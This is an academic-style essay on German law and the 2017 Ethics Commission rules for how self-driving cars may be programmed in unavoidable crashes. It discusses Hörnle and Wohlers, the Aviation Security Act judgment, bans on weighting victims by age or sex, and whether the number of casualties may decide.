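# Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers and the German Ethics Commission on automated driving: who may be harmed in an unavoidable crash

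## The two texts and the German law behind them

In the debate on automated driving, a dilemma is a situation in which every course open to the car will probably kill or seriously injure someone. A human driver in a dilemma has hardly any time to think, but engineers have to program a self-driving car's reaction in advance, so somebody has to decide whom the car may hit. Two German texts address that question: a government commission's report from June 2017 and an article that two criminal law scholars published in early 2018. Both draw on German law about killing some people to save others, most of which is older than the self-driving car.

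The German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving "to develop the necessary ethical guidelines". Its fourteen members first met on 30 September 2016 and delivered twenty rules in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a professor of constitutional law in Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other members included law professors, philosophers, a board member of Daimler, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the ADAC motoring club, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations and an auxiliary bishop of Augsburg. No member came from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists.

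The Commission split its work among five groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer from Würzburg, led the one on "situations involving unavoidable harm". In January 2017 the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke to the members about dilemmas. The members considered cars that drive entirely by themselves, either under defined conditions or everywhere, and conceded that no car yet had the information to predict reliably who would suffer what harm in a crash. According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the Commission's report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

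Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers (2018) published *The Trolley Problem Reloaded* in the first issue of that year's *Goltdammer's Archiv für Strafrecht*, a criminal law journal. Wohlers holds a chair of criminal law in Basel, and Hörnle now heads the criminal law department of a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg. The trolley problem is Philippa Foot's 1967 thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone steers it towards one. The subtitle is the question of how to program autonomous vehicles for dilemmas of life against life. Hörnle and Wohlers favour allowing such cars on the road. Mitsch (2018), in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, reports that they find warnings against hasty licensing too pessimistic. He also lists them, together with Hilgendorf, among the scholars who base the lawfulness of these cars on "permitted risk", the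 idea that society accepts certain dangerous activities for their benefits, and that the law then does not hold people responsible for the rare harm if they took proper care.

### Unlawful, but perhaps not blameworthy

German criminal lawyers examine a possible crime in three steps. They first ask whether the act fits the definition of an offence, such as killing a human being. Then they ask whether it was unlawful or whether the person had a justification, such as self-defence. Finally, they ask whether the person was culpable, since even someone who acted unlawfully may have an excuse and go unpunished.

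A justification and an excuse both end in acquittal, but the distinction matters to the person about to be killed. Self-defence is a right against unlawful attacks only, so the victim may not fight back if the killer has a justification. Mitsch recommends a test that the literature on self-driving cars had neglected. Before calling a killing justified, one should ask whether one is prepared to take the right of self-defence away from the victim.

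The criminal law scholar Hans Welzel published the standard example in 1951. A goods wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and races towards a full passenger train. A railway official foresees the collision and, at the last moment, diverts the wagon onto the only siding, where workers are unloading another wagon. Three of them die, as the official knew they would.

In *Der Weichensteller 4.0*, Wörner applies the three steps to the official's case. The official has killed three people, so the offence is complete. Self-defence does not justify this, because nobody was attacking anyone. That leaves necessity under section 34 of the Criminal Code, which makes an act lawful if it averts a present danger that nothing else could avert, and if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. There was a danger, and there was no other way to stop the wagon. But the justification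 fails at the weighing, because on the almost unanimous German view nobody may weigh human lives against each other, whether by quality (travellers against track workers) or by quantity (fifty against three). Wörner traces this rule to the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution.

So the official acted unlawfully, and section 35 does not excuse him. It covers people who commit an unlawful act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from danger to life, limb or liberty, and the passengers were strangers to him. German lawyers have therefore developed an excuse outside the Code for cases like his, called the supra-statutory excuse. It covers a person who breaks the law in a tragic situation with no good way out. Anyone who culpably created the danger cannot rely on it, and Wörner repeats Armin Engländer's example of a driver who was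 going so far over the speed limit that he can no longer stop.

If the official had left the points alone, he would have acted lawfully, however many passengers died. Wörner explains that the law permits a person to actively intrude on other people's rights only if the interest saved is substantially greater, and otherwise the person has to refrain. Even an official with a special duty to protect the train would not have to sacrifice the workers.

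According to von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, Welzel's argument for the supra-statutory excuse was in substance an argument for acquitting doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" killings and who said after the war that they had given up some patients to save many others. Scholars now generally accept the excuse, but they disagree about whether it covers the railway official. Those who think it does point out that he prevented the greater evil. The view that probably prevails grants the excuse only in a shared danger, where those who die and those who survive all faced death already. That would exclude the official, because the workers on the siding were safe until he threw the points.

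An older case fits road traffic better. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler described a motorist who cannot stop in time and can only steer right or left, with people in the way who cannot step aside. Unlike the official at the points in Welzel's case, who could leave the lever alone, Kohler's motorist can only choose whom to hit. The distinction between acting and refraining, so important in Welzel's case, therefore gives him little guidance. A programmer who must write some instruction for every situation is in much the same position.

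### The Aviation Security Act judgment

The German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act in January 2005, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces, as a last resort, to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane that terrorists were about to use as a weapon, for example against a full football stadium. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006.

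The judges found a violation of the right to life in conjunction with human dignity where innocent people were on board. In the central passage, which von Ungern-Sternberg quotes, the Court describes passengers and crew as victims in need of protection. A state that uses their deaths to rescue others turns them into things, takes away their rights and denies them the value that human beings have for their own sake. If only terrorists are on the plane, the state may shoot. The Court reasons that holding attackers responsible for what they have freely set in motion treats them as persons. The two cases differ in whether the people on board are responsible for the danger, and the number of people on the ground does not change the result.

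The Court ruled only on whether parliament may authorise such a killing beforehand, which is narrower than many references to the judgment suggest. As Wörner points out, it left criminal law to decide how to judge a pilot who fires without that authority, so the pilot could still be excused. But the ruling on advance authorisation is awkward for car software, because programming a car also means deciding beforehand, and for many cases at once.

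The Commission adopts the Court's position. Its report describes the ruling as "not without controversy" and adds that lawmakers should observe it.

Hörnle had long been one of the critics. In a 2008 essay, published in Spanish as *Matar para salvar muchas vidas* (Hörnle 2010), she objects that the passengers' deaths would be a side effect of the rescue, not a means to it. She also doubts that helplessness is enough to make a killing a violation of dignity. In her view, the killing must express contempt for the victims' worth, as it would if the state shot the plane down because the airport is expensive to rebuild or because the passengers are "only foreigners". She argues that a state that merely compares how many individuals will survive treats them all as equals.

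Her results in that essay differ from case to case. The railway official has no justification, because nobody can demand that the workers give up their lives and he owes the passengers no special protection, but she would allow him an excuse beyond section 35. She considers shooting down the plane justified. Its passengers have only minutes to live whatever happens, which weakens their claim without extinguishing it, and their claim conflicts with the state's duty to protect the people on the ground. Hörnle argues that when individual claims are deadlocked in this way, the number of people on each side may decide. She wrote the essay alone, ten years before the joint article, so it cannot be taken as the view she and Wohlers share. Still, she came to the subject unconvinced by the dignity argument on which the Commission relies, and Wörner notes that the joint article argues from different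 basic assumptions than most of the German debate.

### From the driver to the program

In Rule 8 the Commission applies the law of necessity to driving. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save one or more others acts unlawfully, but would "not necessarily be acting culpably". The driver is in the same position as Welzel's official, though the Commission leaves the outcome open.

Hörnle and Wohlers are more definite, and more generous to the driver. Von Ungern-Sternberg discusses a driver who swerves away from a child on the road and towards an adult on the pavement, and she cites the article (pp. 15 f.) for the view that a supra-statutory excuse is available. According to her, the prevailing opinion would normally deny this excuse because the driver has actively redirected the danger towards a person who was safe. She also counts Hörnle and Wohlers (pp. 16 ff.) among those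 who accept the official's choice at the points because it averts the greater evil. None of this contradicts Rule 8, because an excuse presupposes an unlawful act. On either account the driver has done wrong, and the disagreement is only about how readily to excuse it.

The supra-statutory excuse, however, does not extend to programmers. It is for people who act in the tragic moment itself and under extreme psychological pressure, and Wörner observes that a programmer who calmly works through the same situation in the abstract is under no such pressure. The programmer therefore cannot be excused at the third step of the analysis, where German law is lenient towards the driver, and liability depends on whether the program is lawful.

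The Commission has its own reasons for not turning the judgement on the driver into code. Courts make such judgements in retrospect and take special circumstances into account, so the judgements "cannot readily be transformed into abstract/general ex ante appraisals", meaning general assessments made beforehand. Genuine dilemmas also involve unpredictable behaviour by the people affected. The Commission is also concerned about self-determination. On a hillside road with children playing ahead, a driver can choose to go over the cliff or risk killing them. If software controls the car, it may well do what most people would call right, but someone else will have decided whether the driver dies. Rule 8 ends by proposing an independent public agency to collect the lessons of accidents systematically.

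Hörnle and Wohlers share part of this scepticism. Mitsch cites them (p. 25) in support of Volker Erb's argument that the weighing under section 34 includes judgements about the particular case, above all about who is responsible for the danger, which no sensor or computer could make. Mitsch's own examples are a man pointing a gun, who may be a robber or a police officer making a lawful arrest, and a mother who signals that the car should hit her and spare her child. This argument is partly a forecast about technology, made in 2017 and 2018, and better machines could make it outdated. They are less likely to undermine the Commission's point about judging in retrospect.

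A further obstacle to using section 34 for software is that there is no present danger to avert while the programmer is at work. Mitsch again cites the article for this point (p. 23). This fits with the article's reliance on permitted risk, which does not require an emergency. Wörner thinks permitted risk is unavailable too. She argues that it covers errors that remain after careful programming, as when a car wrongly classifies a situation as a dilemma and misses a way out, but not a knowing instruction to swerve into a mother and child to spare five other people.

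In Rule 8 the Commission denies that anyone can program a car's response to a dilemma in an ethically unquestionable way. But the car will still do something, so Rule 9 sets out what its makers may and may not program it to do. The Commission strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age or sex. It also forbids makers "to offset victims against one another", though "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Those who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

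## Telling victims apart by age, sex or health

In the first sentence of Rule 9, the Commission strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" when an accident is unavoidable. As examples it lists age, gender and a person's physical or mental constitution. These are all traits rather than conduct, so a program that took account of who had run a red light would not obviously fall under the ban.

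The Commission offers little separate argument for this sentence. The section of its report headed "No selection of humans" is about sacrificing a few people to save many and doesn't return to age or health, so the reasons have to come from the Commission's general premises. It argues that a constitutional state normally weighs interests against each other and forbids very few things absolutely. Its example is the torture of prisoners, which stays forbidden whatever it might achieve, because it contradicts the values on which the state rests. The Commission regards the individual as "sacrosanct" in the same way. If every life has the same worth, a person's age or health can't make their death count for less, and a program that ranks possible victims is wrong even if the car never has an accident.

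Von Ungern-Sternberg makes the fuller legal argument that human dignity forbids grading people's right to life by personal criteria. She thinks the memory of the Nazi state makes further reasons unnecessary for race, religion and sex. Age is harder because the law routinely allows distinctions based on it, for instance in voting rights and life insurance premiums. She answers that these rules are based on maturity or the statistical risk of a payout, not the value of a life. An 18-year-old will live with the results of an election for much longer than an 88-year-old, yet each has one vote. German courts likewise do not punish the killing of a young person more severely than the killing of an old one. She adds that dignity also binds private parties such as car makers, and that other legal systems could reach the same result through their bans on discrimination.

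It is uncertain whether Hörnle and Wohlers accept the ban. Mitsch and von Ungern-Sternberg cite Hörnle and Wohlers's article on other questions, and von Ungern-Sternberg names only the Commission in support of the ban. Attributing to them a view on personal features, or a reason for one, would therefore be guesswork. Hörnle's earlier essay, which uses contempt for the victims' worth as a test, offers a hint about her own thinking. That test easily supports a ban on ranking people by origin or social standing. It supports a ban on ranking by age less clearly, since someone may spare a child because the older person has already had a long life, without feeling contempt.

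### A child and an older pedestrian

Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a car that must hit either a child crossing the road or an older passer-by at the roadside, and whichever one it hits is certain to die. Most people would want to save the child, but the ban does not allow the program to do so because of age.

An interviewer put almost the same case to Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission and professor of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The interview, TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". This demand makes sense if it means that programmers must decide without regard to who the two people are. No programmer could follow it literally, because any instruction will kill one of the two.

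A program could choose between victims at random, which would give both the same chance. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites the American draft lottery for the Vietnam War as a precedent for distributing mortal risk by lot. A program could also tell the car to brake and stay in its lane, whoever is in front of it. For a human driver, German law strongly favours remaining passive, which would support staying in lane. But Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, argues that this preference does not apply to a programmer, who chooses between option A and option B, and cites her article with Wohlers (pp. 23–24) for the point. An instruction to stay in lane is therefore as much a decision as an instruction to swerve, and it also needs a reason. Its advantage under Rule 9 is that it requires no information about the victims.

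Some differences between two people still matter under the ban. In Mitsch's example, a four-year-old has run after a ball, and the mother signals that the car should hit her instead. Mitsch thinks that her consent would justify injuring her, and that consent and necessity together could make even killing her lawful. Hitting the child would be unlawful, because the driver had another way to avert the danger. This argument protects the child because of what the mother wants, not because of either person's age. It would not apply if both were strangers who had given no sign.

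### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine, a website at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects public opinion on such cases. Visitors see a driverless car about to crash and choose between two outcomes. The scenarios vary the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published results in *Nature* from about 40 million decisions by millions of people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

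According to the German Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, the study aimed to find out whether society agrees on how such systems should react. Participants largely agreed about age. Von Ungern-Sternberg reports that the organisers concluded the law should follow the preference for children, but Awad and colleagues made a weaker claim. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car kills a child in a dilemma.

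Von Ungern-Sternberg does not dispute the finding, but she argues that a majority cannot settle this kind of question, because fundamental rights protect people against majorities too. The obstacle is especially high in Germany, where not even a constitutional amendment may touch the principle of human dignity. The Commission took a similar position before the results appeared. Its Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations".

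Participants also tended, though more weakly, to spare athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless, preferences that hardly anyone would write into law. A defender of sparing the young therefore needs an argument about age that does not apply to weight or income, and the survey adds little to such an argument. The sample is also a problem, because participants chose to take part and many were young, educated men.

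### Ranking people and predicting injuries

The outcome is certain in all these scenarios, but real crash software would work with probabilities. Von Ungern-Sternberg gives the example of a pedestrian on the pavement who has an 85% chance of injury and a 55% chance of death if the car swerves. Using probabilities makes the ban much harder to apply, because the same collision endangers some people more than others.

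She quotes figures from a 2008 article by Leonard Evans on traffic deaths. If a man and a woman of similar age are the drivers in a crash, the woman is 28% more likely to die. If one driver is 20 and the other 70, the older one is three times as likely to die. These figures are for people in cars, and the differences among pedestrians may be larger or smaller, but age and sex clearly help predict who will survive.

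A program can use that information to rank people or to predict injuries. Suppose it adds up the expected loss for everyone in danger on each possible course, where each person's loss is *w* × *p*, *p* is the probability that the person dies on that course, and *w* is how much that death counts. The program ranks people if *w* depends on age or sex, and predicts injuries if *p* depends on them while *w* stays the same for everyone.

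Whether a program counts deaths or years of life lost can change whom the car hits. In an invented example, a car must hit either a 20-year-old, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or a 70-year-old, who would have a 30% chance. If all deaths count equally, the expected loss is 0.1 deaths for the young person and 0.3 for the old one, so the car steers towards the young person. If the program counts years of life lost, and the two have 60 and 15 years left, the expected losses are 6 and 4.5 years, so the car steers towards the old person. The ban plainly covers counting by years. Von Ungern-Sternberg expressly rejects this method too, on the ground that statistical life expectancy may not reduce anyone's right to life.

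She thinks, however, that software may use age and sex to predict how badly someone would be hurt. Ignoring them would make the predictions less accurate and put women and older people at a disadvantage. For example, a program might treat a slow collision with an 80-year-old as harmless because it would not hurt an average adult. She argues that the law ranks life above health and health above property, so crash software must give the highest priority to avoiding deaths and serious injuries. To do that, it must use the statistical link between personal features and vulnerability. She accepts that this is a form of discrimination, and that the car will often hit men and younger people as a result, but she considers it justified.

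German law already tolerates something similar in medicine. The rules for allocating donated organs, which von Ungern-Sternberg discusses earlier in the same article, take into account a transplant's chance of success, which depends on the patient's body. But a patient who does not get an organ dies of an illness, while the young man dies because a program directed a car at him. Von Ungern-Sternberg says that targeted killing needs a much stronger justification than the distribution of help.

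The objection to her view is that the young man's death still depends on his age and sex. Suppose that in each of 100 crashes a car must hit either a man, with a 10% risk of death, or a woman of the same age, whose risk is 28% higher, at 12.8%. If a coin toss decides, about 5 men and 6.4 women die. If the program minimises deaths, this modest difference in risk makes it hit the man every time, so 10 men and no women die. That saves 1.4 lives overall but doubles the deaths among men. Disadvantages based on age at least balance out somewhat over a lifetime, because people who are more likely to be hit at 20 benefit at 70, but men never get a similar benefit in return for the disadvantage based on sex.

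Sparing the more vulnerable person can also lead to odd results. In the Evans figures, a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one, so a car that had to hit one of them would hit the sober driver. It would also hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that a program based on responsibility would favor the opposite, because it would count riding without a helmet against the cyclist.

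The wording of Rule 9 also counts against her argument. The Commission prohibits "any distinction" and names "physical constitution", which includes frailty. One could read the rule more narrowly, as a ban on treating some lives as worth less, and that reading fits its purpose better. Even then, her argument has a gap. The law's ranking of life above property explains why a car should hit a fence rather than a person, but it does not alone explain why, between two people, the car should hit the one more likely to survive. That requires the further premise that fewer expected deaths is a good enough reason to choose between people, and the Commission says only that such programming "may be justifiable".

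### The ban in the Road Traffic Act

Parliament took up the ban in the Autonomous Driving Act, which added new provisions to the Road Traffic Act in July 2021. They apply to vehicles that can perform the driving task independently and without a person driving, according to the statutory text quoted in *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?* (Kirchmair, 2021). They do not apply to a car whose driver only hands over control for a stretch of motorway.

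Section 1e(2) no. 2, as enacted in 2021, requires these vehicles to obey the traffic rules by themselves and to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take account of their importance, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system must not provide for any further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics (in German, *keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale*).

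The last condition turns the first sentence of Rule 9 into binding law, with some changes. Parliament left out the list of examples, so it is unclear whether wearing a helmet is a personal characteristic. The condition covers danger to life, whereas Rule 9 covers every unavoidable accident, including one where two people each risk a broken leg. The statute also prohibits "weighting", whereas the Commission prohibits any "distinction". Weighting corresponds to *w* in the formula above. A manufacturer whose software uses age only to estimate *p* could therefore argue that it complies with the Act, and would have a better case than under Rule 9. An opponent could reply that a system which regularly steers towards young men gives their safety less weight in practice, whatever the variable is called. The statute does not mention the number of victims.

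## Whether the number of casualties may decide

Unlike parliament, the Commission dealt with the number of victims, in Rule 9. The rule forbids makers to offset victims against one another, but then allows that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". A car that swerves to avoid five people and kills one seems to fall under both sentences, because it reduces the number of victims by sacrificing one person for the others. The Commission gives its reasons in section 1.6 of its report, under a heading that rejects offsetting but endorses a "principle of damage minimization".

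### The Commission's reasoning

The Commission starts from the Aviation Security Act judgment and accepts that lawmakers may not authorise the sacrifice of innocent people. It then argues that crash programming is different because the engineers writing the software don't know who will be hurt. A pilot who shoots down a plane, by contrast, kills particular passengers, and in the trolley problem the people on the tracks are already there. The Commission concludes that programming cars to minimise casualties "could" be justified if it lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The program would then have been in the interests even of those it later kills, as long as nobody could yet identify them.

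This conclusion is only that such a program need not violate human dignity, which leaves open whether it is lawful under the Criminal Code. The conclusion covers deaths as well as injuries, because section 1.6 refers to the lowest possible number of people "injured or killed", although Rule 9 mentions only "personal injuries".

The Commission cites *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2015), in which the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin examine a program that weighs possible victims against each other to keep the number and severity of injuries low. As von Ungern-Sternberg summarises their argument, a moral rule must serve the interests of everyone affected, judged before the accident (ex ante). A rule that reduces deaths passes this test because it improves everyone's chance of surviving in traffic. People who reject utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with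 the best total consequences, can also accept this argument, because it asks whether each person individually would want the rule and doesn't add up gains and losses across people.

The Commission compares programming cars to minimise casualties with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be, but reducing the overall risk of infection is in everyone's interest. The comparison fits the moment when engineers write the program, because they do not know who will be harmed either. It fits the crash less well, because the car's sensors have already located the person in the next lane when the car swerves. A doctor who knew that an injection would kill a particular patient would not give it. Anyone who relies on the comparison has to explain why the moment of programming is the one that matters.

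In the next paragraph the Commission refuses to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It calls every killing by an autonomous vehicle wrong "without exception" and adds that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others. Kirchmair objects that this leaves the Commission's position completely confused, because it has just explained why the future victims would have agreed to the program. He attributes the inconsistency to disagreement among the members, and von Ungern-Sternberg also reports that they were divided on this question.

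The two passages are compatible if one judges the program separately from each death it causes. The Commission suggests this in another comparison, with an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. That death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. Likewise, a program that minimises casualties might be lawful although each death it causes is a wrong. But the airbag malfunctioned, while a car that swerves into one person to spare five has done what its makers intended.

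A second way to reconcile the passages is to limit programming that minimises casualties to measures that do not redirect the danger, such as braking early and hard. The Commission would then have permitted very little, since such measures are uncontroversial.

### Who gains from a minimising program

A simple case can test the condition that everyone's risk must fall equally. Five people are in the car's lane and one is in the next. The car cannot stop, and whoever it hits will die. If each of the six is equally likely to be in any position, each has a 5/6 chance of being in the group of five and a 1/6 chance of being alone. Each person's risk of death is therefore 5/6 if the car holds its course and 1/6 if it minimises deaths. Before knowing their positions, all six would choose the minimising program, even if they thought only of themselves.

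Now suppose that one of the six is the lone person nine times out of ten. Her risk of being killed is 0.1 if the car holds its course and 0.9 if it minimises deaths. She has good reason to reject the program, although it saves four lives in every crash. A coin toss between the two lanes would give all six the same risk.

| Program | Risk if all positions are equally likely | Risk for the person who is alone nine times in ten | Average deaths per crash |
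|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 5/6 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Minimise deaths | 1/6 | 0.9 | 1 |

If *q* is the probability that a person is the lone one, her risk is 1 − *q* when the car holds its course and *q* when it minimises casualties. The minimising program lowers her risk by 1 − 2*q*, so she gains only if *q* is below one half. Everyone gains equally only if *q* is the same for everyone. Someone with a *q* of 0.3 gains 0.4, and someone with a *q* of 0.02 gains 0.96. Taken literally, the Commission's condition therefore fails if people's habits give them different values of *q*. A weaker condition, that everyone's risk must fall somewhat, would be easier to meet and would still support the argument about interests.

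Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks that minimising casualties does not systematically disadvantage any group, because chance determines whether someone is in the larger or the smaller group. Over the years, this is probably true for most people. A woman who cycles to work alone may stand in a crowd at a crossing that evening. It is less obviously true of someone who always walks alone on country roads, compared with a child who walks to school with the class. The Commission gives no figures on how many people would be in the smaller group in most of the dilemmas they might face.

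It also doesn't specify what the risk should be compared with. Suppose that self-driving cars cut a lone walker's yearly risk of death from 20 in a million to 5, and that programming them to minimise casualties raises it to 6. She is much safer than among human drivers, but less safe than if the same cars held their course. If human driving is the baseline, almost any program would pass, even one that always sacrificed the old, which the Commission strictly forbids. The condition is useful only if one compares different programs for the same cars.

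Makers also have to decide what to count. The Commission prefers property damage to injury and injury to death, and after that wants as few victims as possible. This ranking gives no clear answer when the harms are only probable. Suppose a car can hit either five people who each have a 10% chance of dying or one person with an 80% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 for the group and 0.8 for the single person. A program would hit the group if it minimised expected deaths, but the single person if it minimised the number of people hit. In 2023, Kirchmair thought it realistic that software could count the people on each course, but that reliable predictions of who would survive were much further off. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50% risk of brain damage is worse than a 10% risk of death, and concludes that crash software needs graded rules for such comparisons.

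### The official at the points and the driver of the tram

Wörner thinks the ex ante argument fails regardless of these details. In her example, five young people suddenly run into the road. Because of oncoming traffic, the car can avoid killing them only by swerving to the right, where it would kill a mother and her child. Wörner argues that the programmer is bound by the same law as Welzel's railway official and may not program the car to swerve. She admits that letting five people die to spare two is hardly satisfying.

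Wörner's opponents, among them the Commission member Eric Hilgendorf, reply that the official merely applies rules, whereas the programmer makes them, without knowing who the victims will be and in order to reduce overall risk. Wörner answers that not knowing who the victims are does not put the programmer above the law. She argues that only parliament could permit the sacrifice of a few to save many, and that its attempt to do so in the Aviation Security Act failed. Here she directly disagrees with the Commission, which holds that the judgment does not settle the matter because the victims' identities are unknown.

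Hörnle compares the cases differently, arguing in her essay on human–robot interaction that the law's preference for remaining passive does not apply to programmers. An older philosophical distinction helps show why this matters for the number of casualties. In Foot's original case, the tram driver has to choose. As Kirchmair recounts, Foot thought that the driver faces two duties not to kill and may therefore choose the track with fewer people. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander, who would have to kill one person to help five. Welzel's official is such a bystander, while a maker whose car will run someone over on either course looks more like Foot's driver, who has the better case for choosing the course with fewer casualties.

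Wörner reports a related legal argument by the criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend. According to Weigend, the programmer has a duty not to program the car to kill the people ahead and a duty not to program it to kill the person at the side. Since nobody can fulfil both duties, either program is lawful, and the choice may be left to a random generator. Wörner denies that the duties conflict, because the programmer can fulfil both by not programming a killing, while saving the five people ahead requires a positive command to swerve.

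This reply is weak if it depends on the difference between writing a command and not writing one. Software also steers a self-driving car that stays in its lane, and on a bend it has to turn the wheel to do so. Wörner's better argument is that the mother and child are safe until the car turns towards them. Mitsch similarly observes that the programmer creates a danger rather than averting one, at least for the people towards whom the car will steer. If those people have a stronger claim to be left alone than the five have to be rescued, it makes no difference that the software is active on both courses.

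Hörnle and Wohlers's answer is known only in outline. According to Wörner, they call for a critical discussion of the Anglo-American approaches that take consequences into account (pp. 29 ff.). They stress the circumstances of the individual case and want to consider surveys of public opinion. In this context, Wörner mentions the play *Terror*, in which the audience votes on whether to convict a pilot who shot down a hijacked airliner. She also reports that Hörnle and Wohlers accuse other scholars of blocking the debate, and complains that the two do not address the weighty opposing arguments.

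Von Ungern-Sternberg cites Hörnle and Wohlers on the human driver and the railway official, but not in her defence of counting by software, and she does not report whether they conclude that a program may, or even must, count victims. Their answer to the dignity objection is not established either. One possible argument comes from Hörnle's essay on the hijacked plane, in which numbers may decide between deadlocked claims. If a programmer has no passive option, the claims of the people in the two lanes may well be deadlocked in Hörnle's sense, and the program would spare the larger group. This reconstruction would fit what Hörnle has written alone, but it is not an established position of the joint article.

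### Counting, dignity and the right to life

Von Ungern-Sternberg argues for taking the number of casualties into account, using the example of a car that will kill four pedestrians unless it swerves and kills one. She accepts that weighing victims by number is taboo in German law, where judges and scholars prefer to let events take their course. But she argues that this is also a decision against someone, and that societies usually use politics and technology to overcome fate rather than treat it as a guide. She suspects that numbers influenced even the Constitutional Court. The court left the police free to shoot an attacker, who typically acts alone or with a few others, even though the shot may hit someone who is not criminally responsible or harm bystanders.

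Her main argument is that a program that minimises casualties differs from a power to shoot down planes. A law permitting the shooting directly curtails the passengers' right to life, whereas a law on crash software distributes the risks of driving so as to protect as many lives as possible, which is one way for the state to fulfil its duty to protect life. This aim is compatible with everyone's equal right to life because the program counts people without regard to who they are. She concludes that the constitution permits counting but does not require it.

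She adds that the law already counts victims elsewhere. Courts punish killing several people more severely than killing one, doctors in a disaster try to save as many patients as they can, and the expected number of civilian deaths affects whether a military attack is lawful. But the sentencing rule shows only that every additional death matters, not that someone may kill one person to prevent two deaths. Disaster medicine concerns only whom to help. Of the three, only the law of war permits people to cause the deaths of bystanders within numerical limits, and few people would accept it as a model for road traffic.

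Wörner's strongest objection is that if saving many people could justify sacrificing one who is not in danger, doctors could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. One can answer with the distinction Hörnle drew for the hijacked plane. The surgeon needs the donor's body, whereas the death of the person in the next lane is a side effect that contributes nothing to the rescue. But the ex ante argument doesn't include this distinction. A lottery that selected healthy people as donors might also lower everyone's risk of dying, so reducing everyone's risk equally cannot be enough to justify the sacrifice. Anyone who defends programming cars to minimise casualties has to add a ban on using people as means and show that swerving does not violate it.

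Kirchmair shifts the question from the German guarantee of human dignity to Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take precautions against deadly dangers. He argues that the state cannot avoid responsibility by choosing a different rule. If it requires cars to minimise casualties, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. If it forbids this, it lets more people die who could have been saved. A random choice also leads to more deaths overall, and if the state sets no rule, it leaves the decision to companies.

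Article 2 of the Convention lists the purposes that may justify deadly force, such as making a lawful arrest or defending someone against unlawful violence, and Kirchmair concedes that none of them covers a traffic dilemma. He relies instead on the *Finogenov* case, about the gas that Russian forces used to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre. The European Court of Human Rights did not consider the use of gas a violation of the right to life, and the decisive reason was that the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair acknowledges an important difference between the cases, because the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, whereas a swerving car does not benefit the person in the next lane.

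Kirchmair also argues that the hijacked plane is a misleading model because crash software usually compares probabilities of harm rather than certain deaths. That is true of most accidents, but hard cases remain, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He concludes that Article 2 arguably neither prohibits nor requires minimising casualties, though the duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when death in the smaller one is almost certain.

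### When everyone is already in danger

In one situation, where several lives are "already imminently threatened", the Commission finds it reasonable to demand the course of action in which the fewest people die. But its members could not reach a consensus on this and recommended further study.

Kohler's example of the motorist shows why the choice seems easier when everyone involved is already in danger. Suppose a car will kill three people, A, B and C, unless it steers left, in which case only A dies. A dies on either course, so steering left saves two people without making anyone worse off. This argument doesn't need to assume equal risk. But if the car could also steer right and kill only C, the program would have to choose between A and C. According to Wörner, the prevailing opinion is that killing any member of such a group is unlawful because the rescuer must choose to save some of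 the doomed at the expense of others. She is more lenient about software. In her view, if all the people are already in the car's path, the programmer owes each of them a duty to make the car avoid a collision as far as possible. If a general command to swerve then fails to save everyone, she would treat the remaining deaths as a question of negligence, limited by permitted risk.

The Commission's openness here is hard to reconcile with its respect for the Aviation Security Act judgment. The passengers on a hijacked plane will also die whatever the state does, yet the Court refused to let parliament authorise shooting the plane down. The Commission would need to explain why imminent death should make a difference in a car crash when it made none in that judgment.

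The scope of the Commission's exception also depends on who belongs to the endangered group. Kirchmair suggests that all road users could form one community of danger, because they face similar risks and don't know beforehand whether they will be among the many or the few. The group would then include the lone person in the next lane as well as the five ahead. Minimising casualties would be acceptable in nearly every dilemma, and almost nothing would remain of the Commission's ban on offsetting victims. On a narrower view, the group includes only people whom the car would hit if nothing changed, which excludes the lone person.

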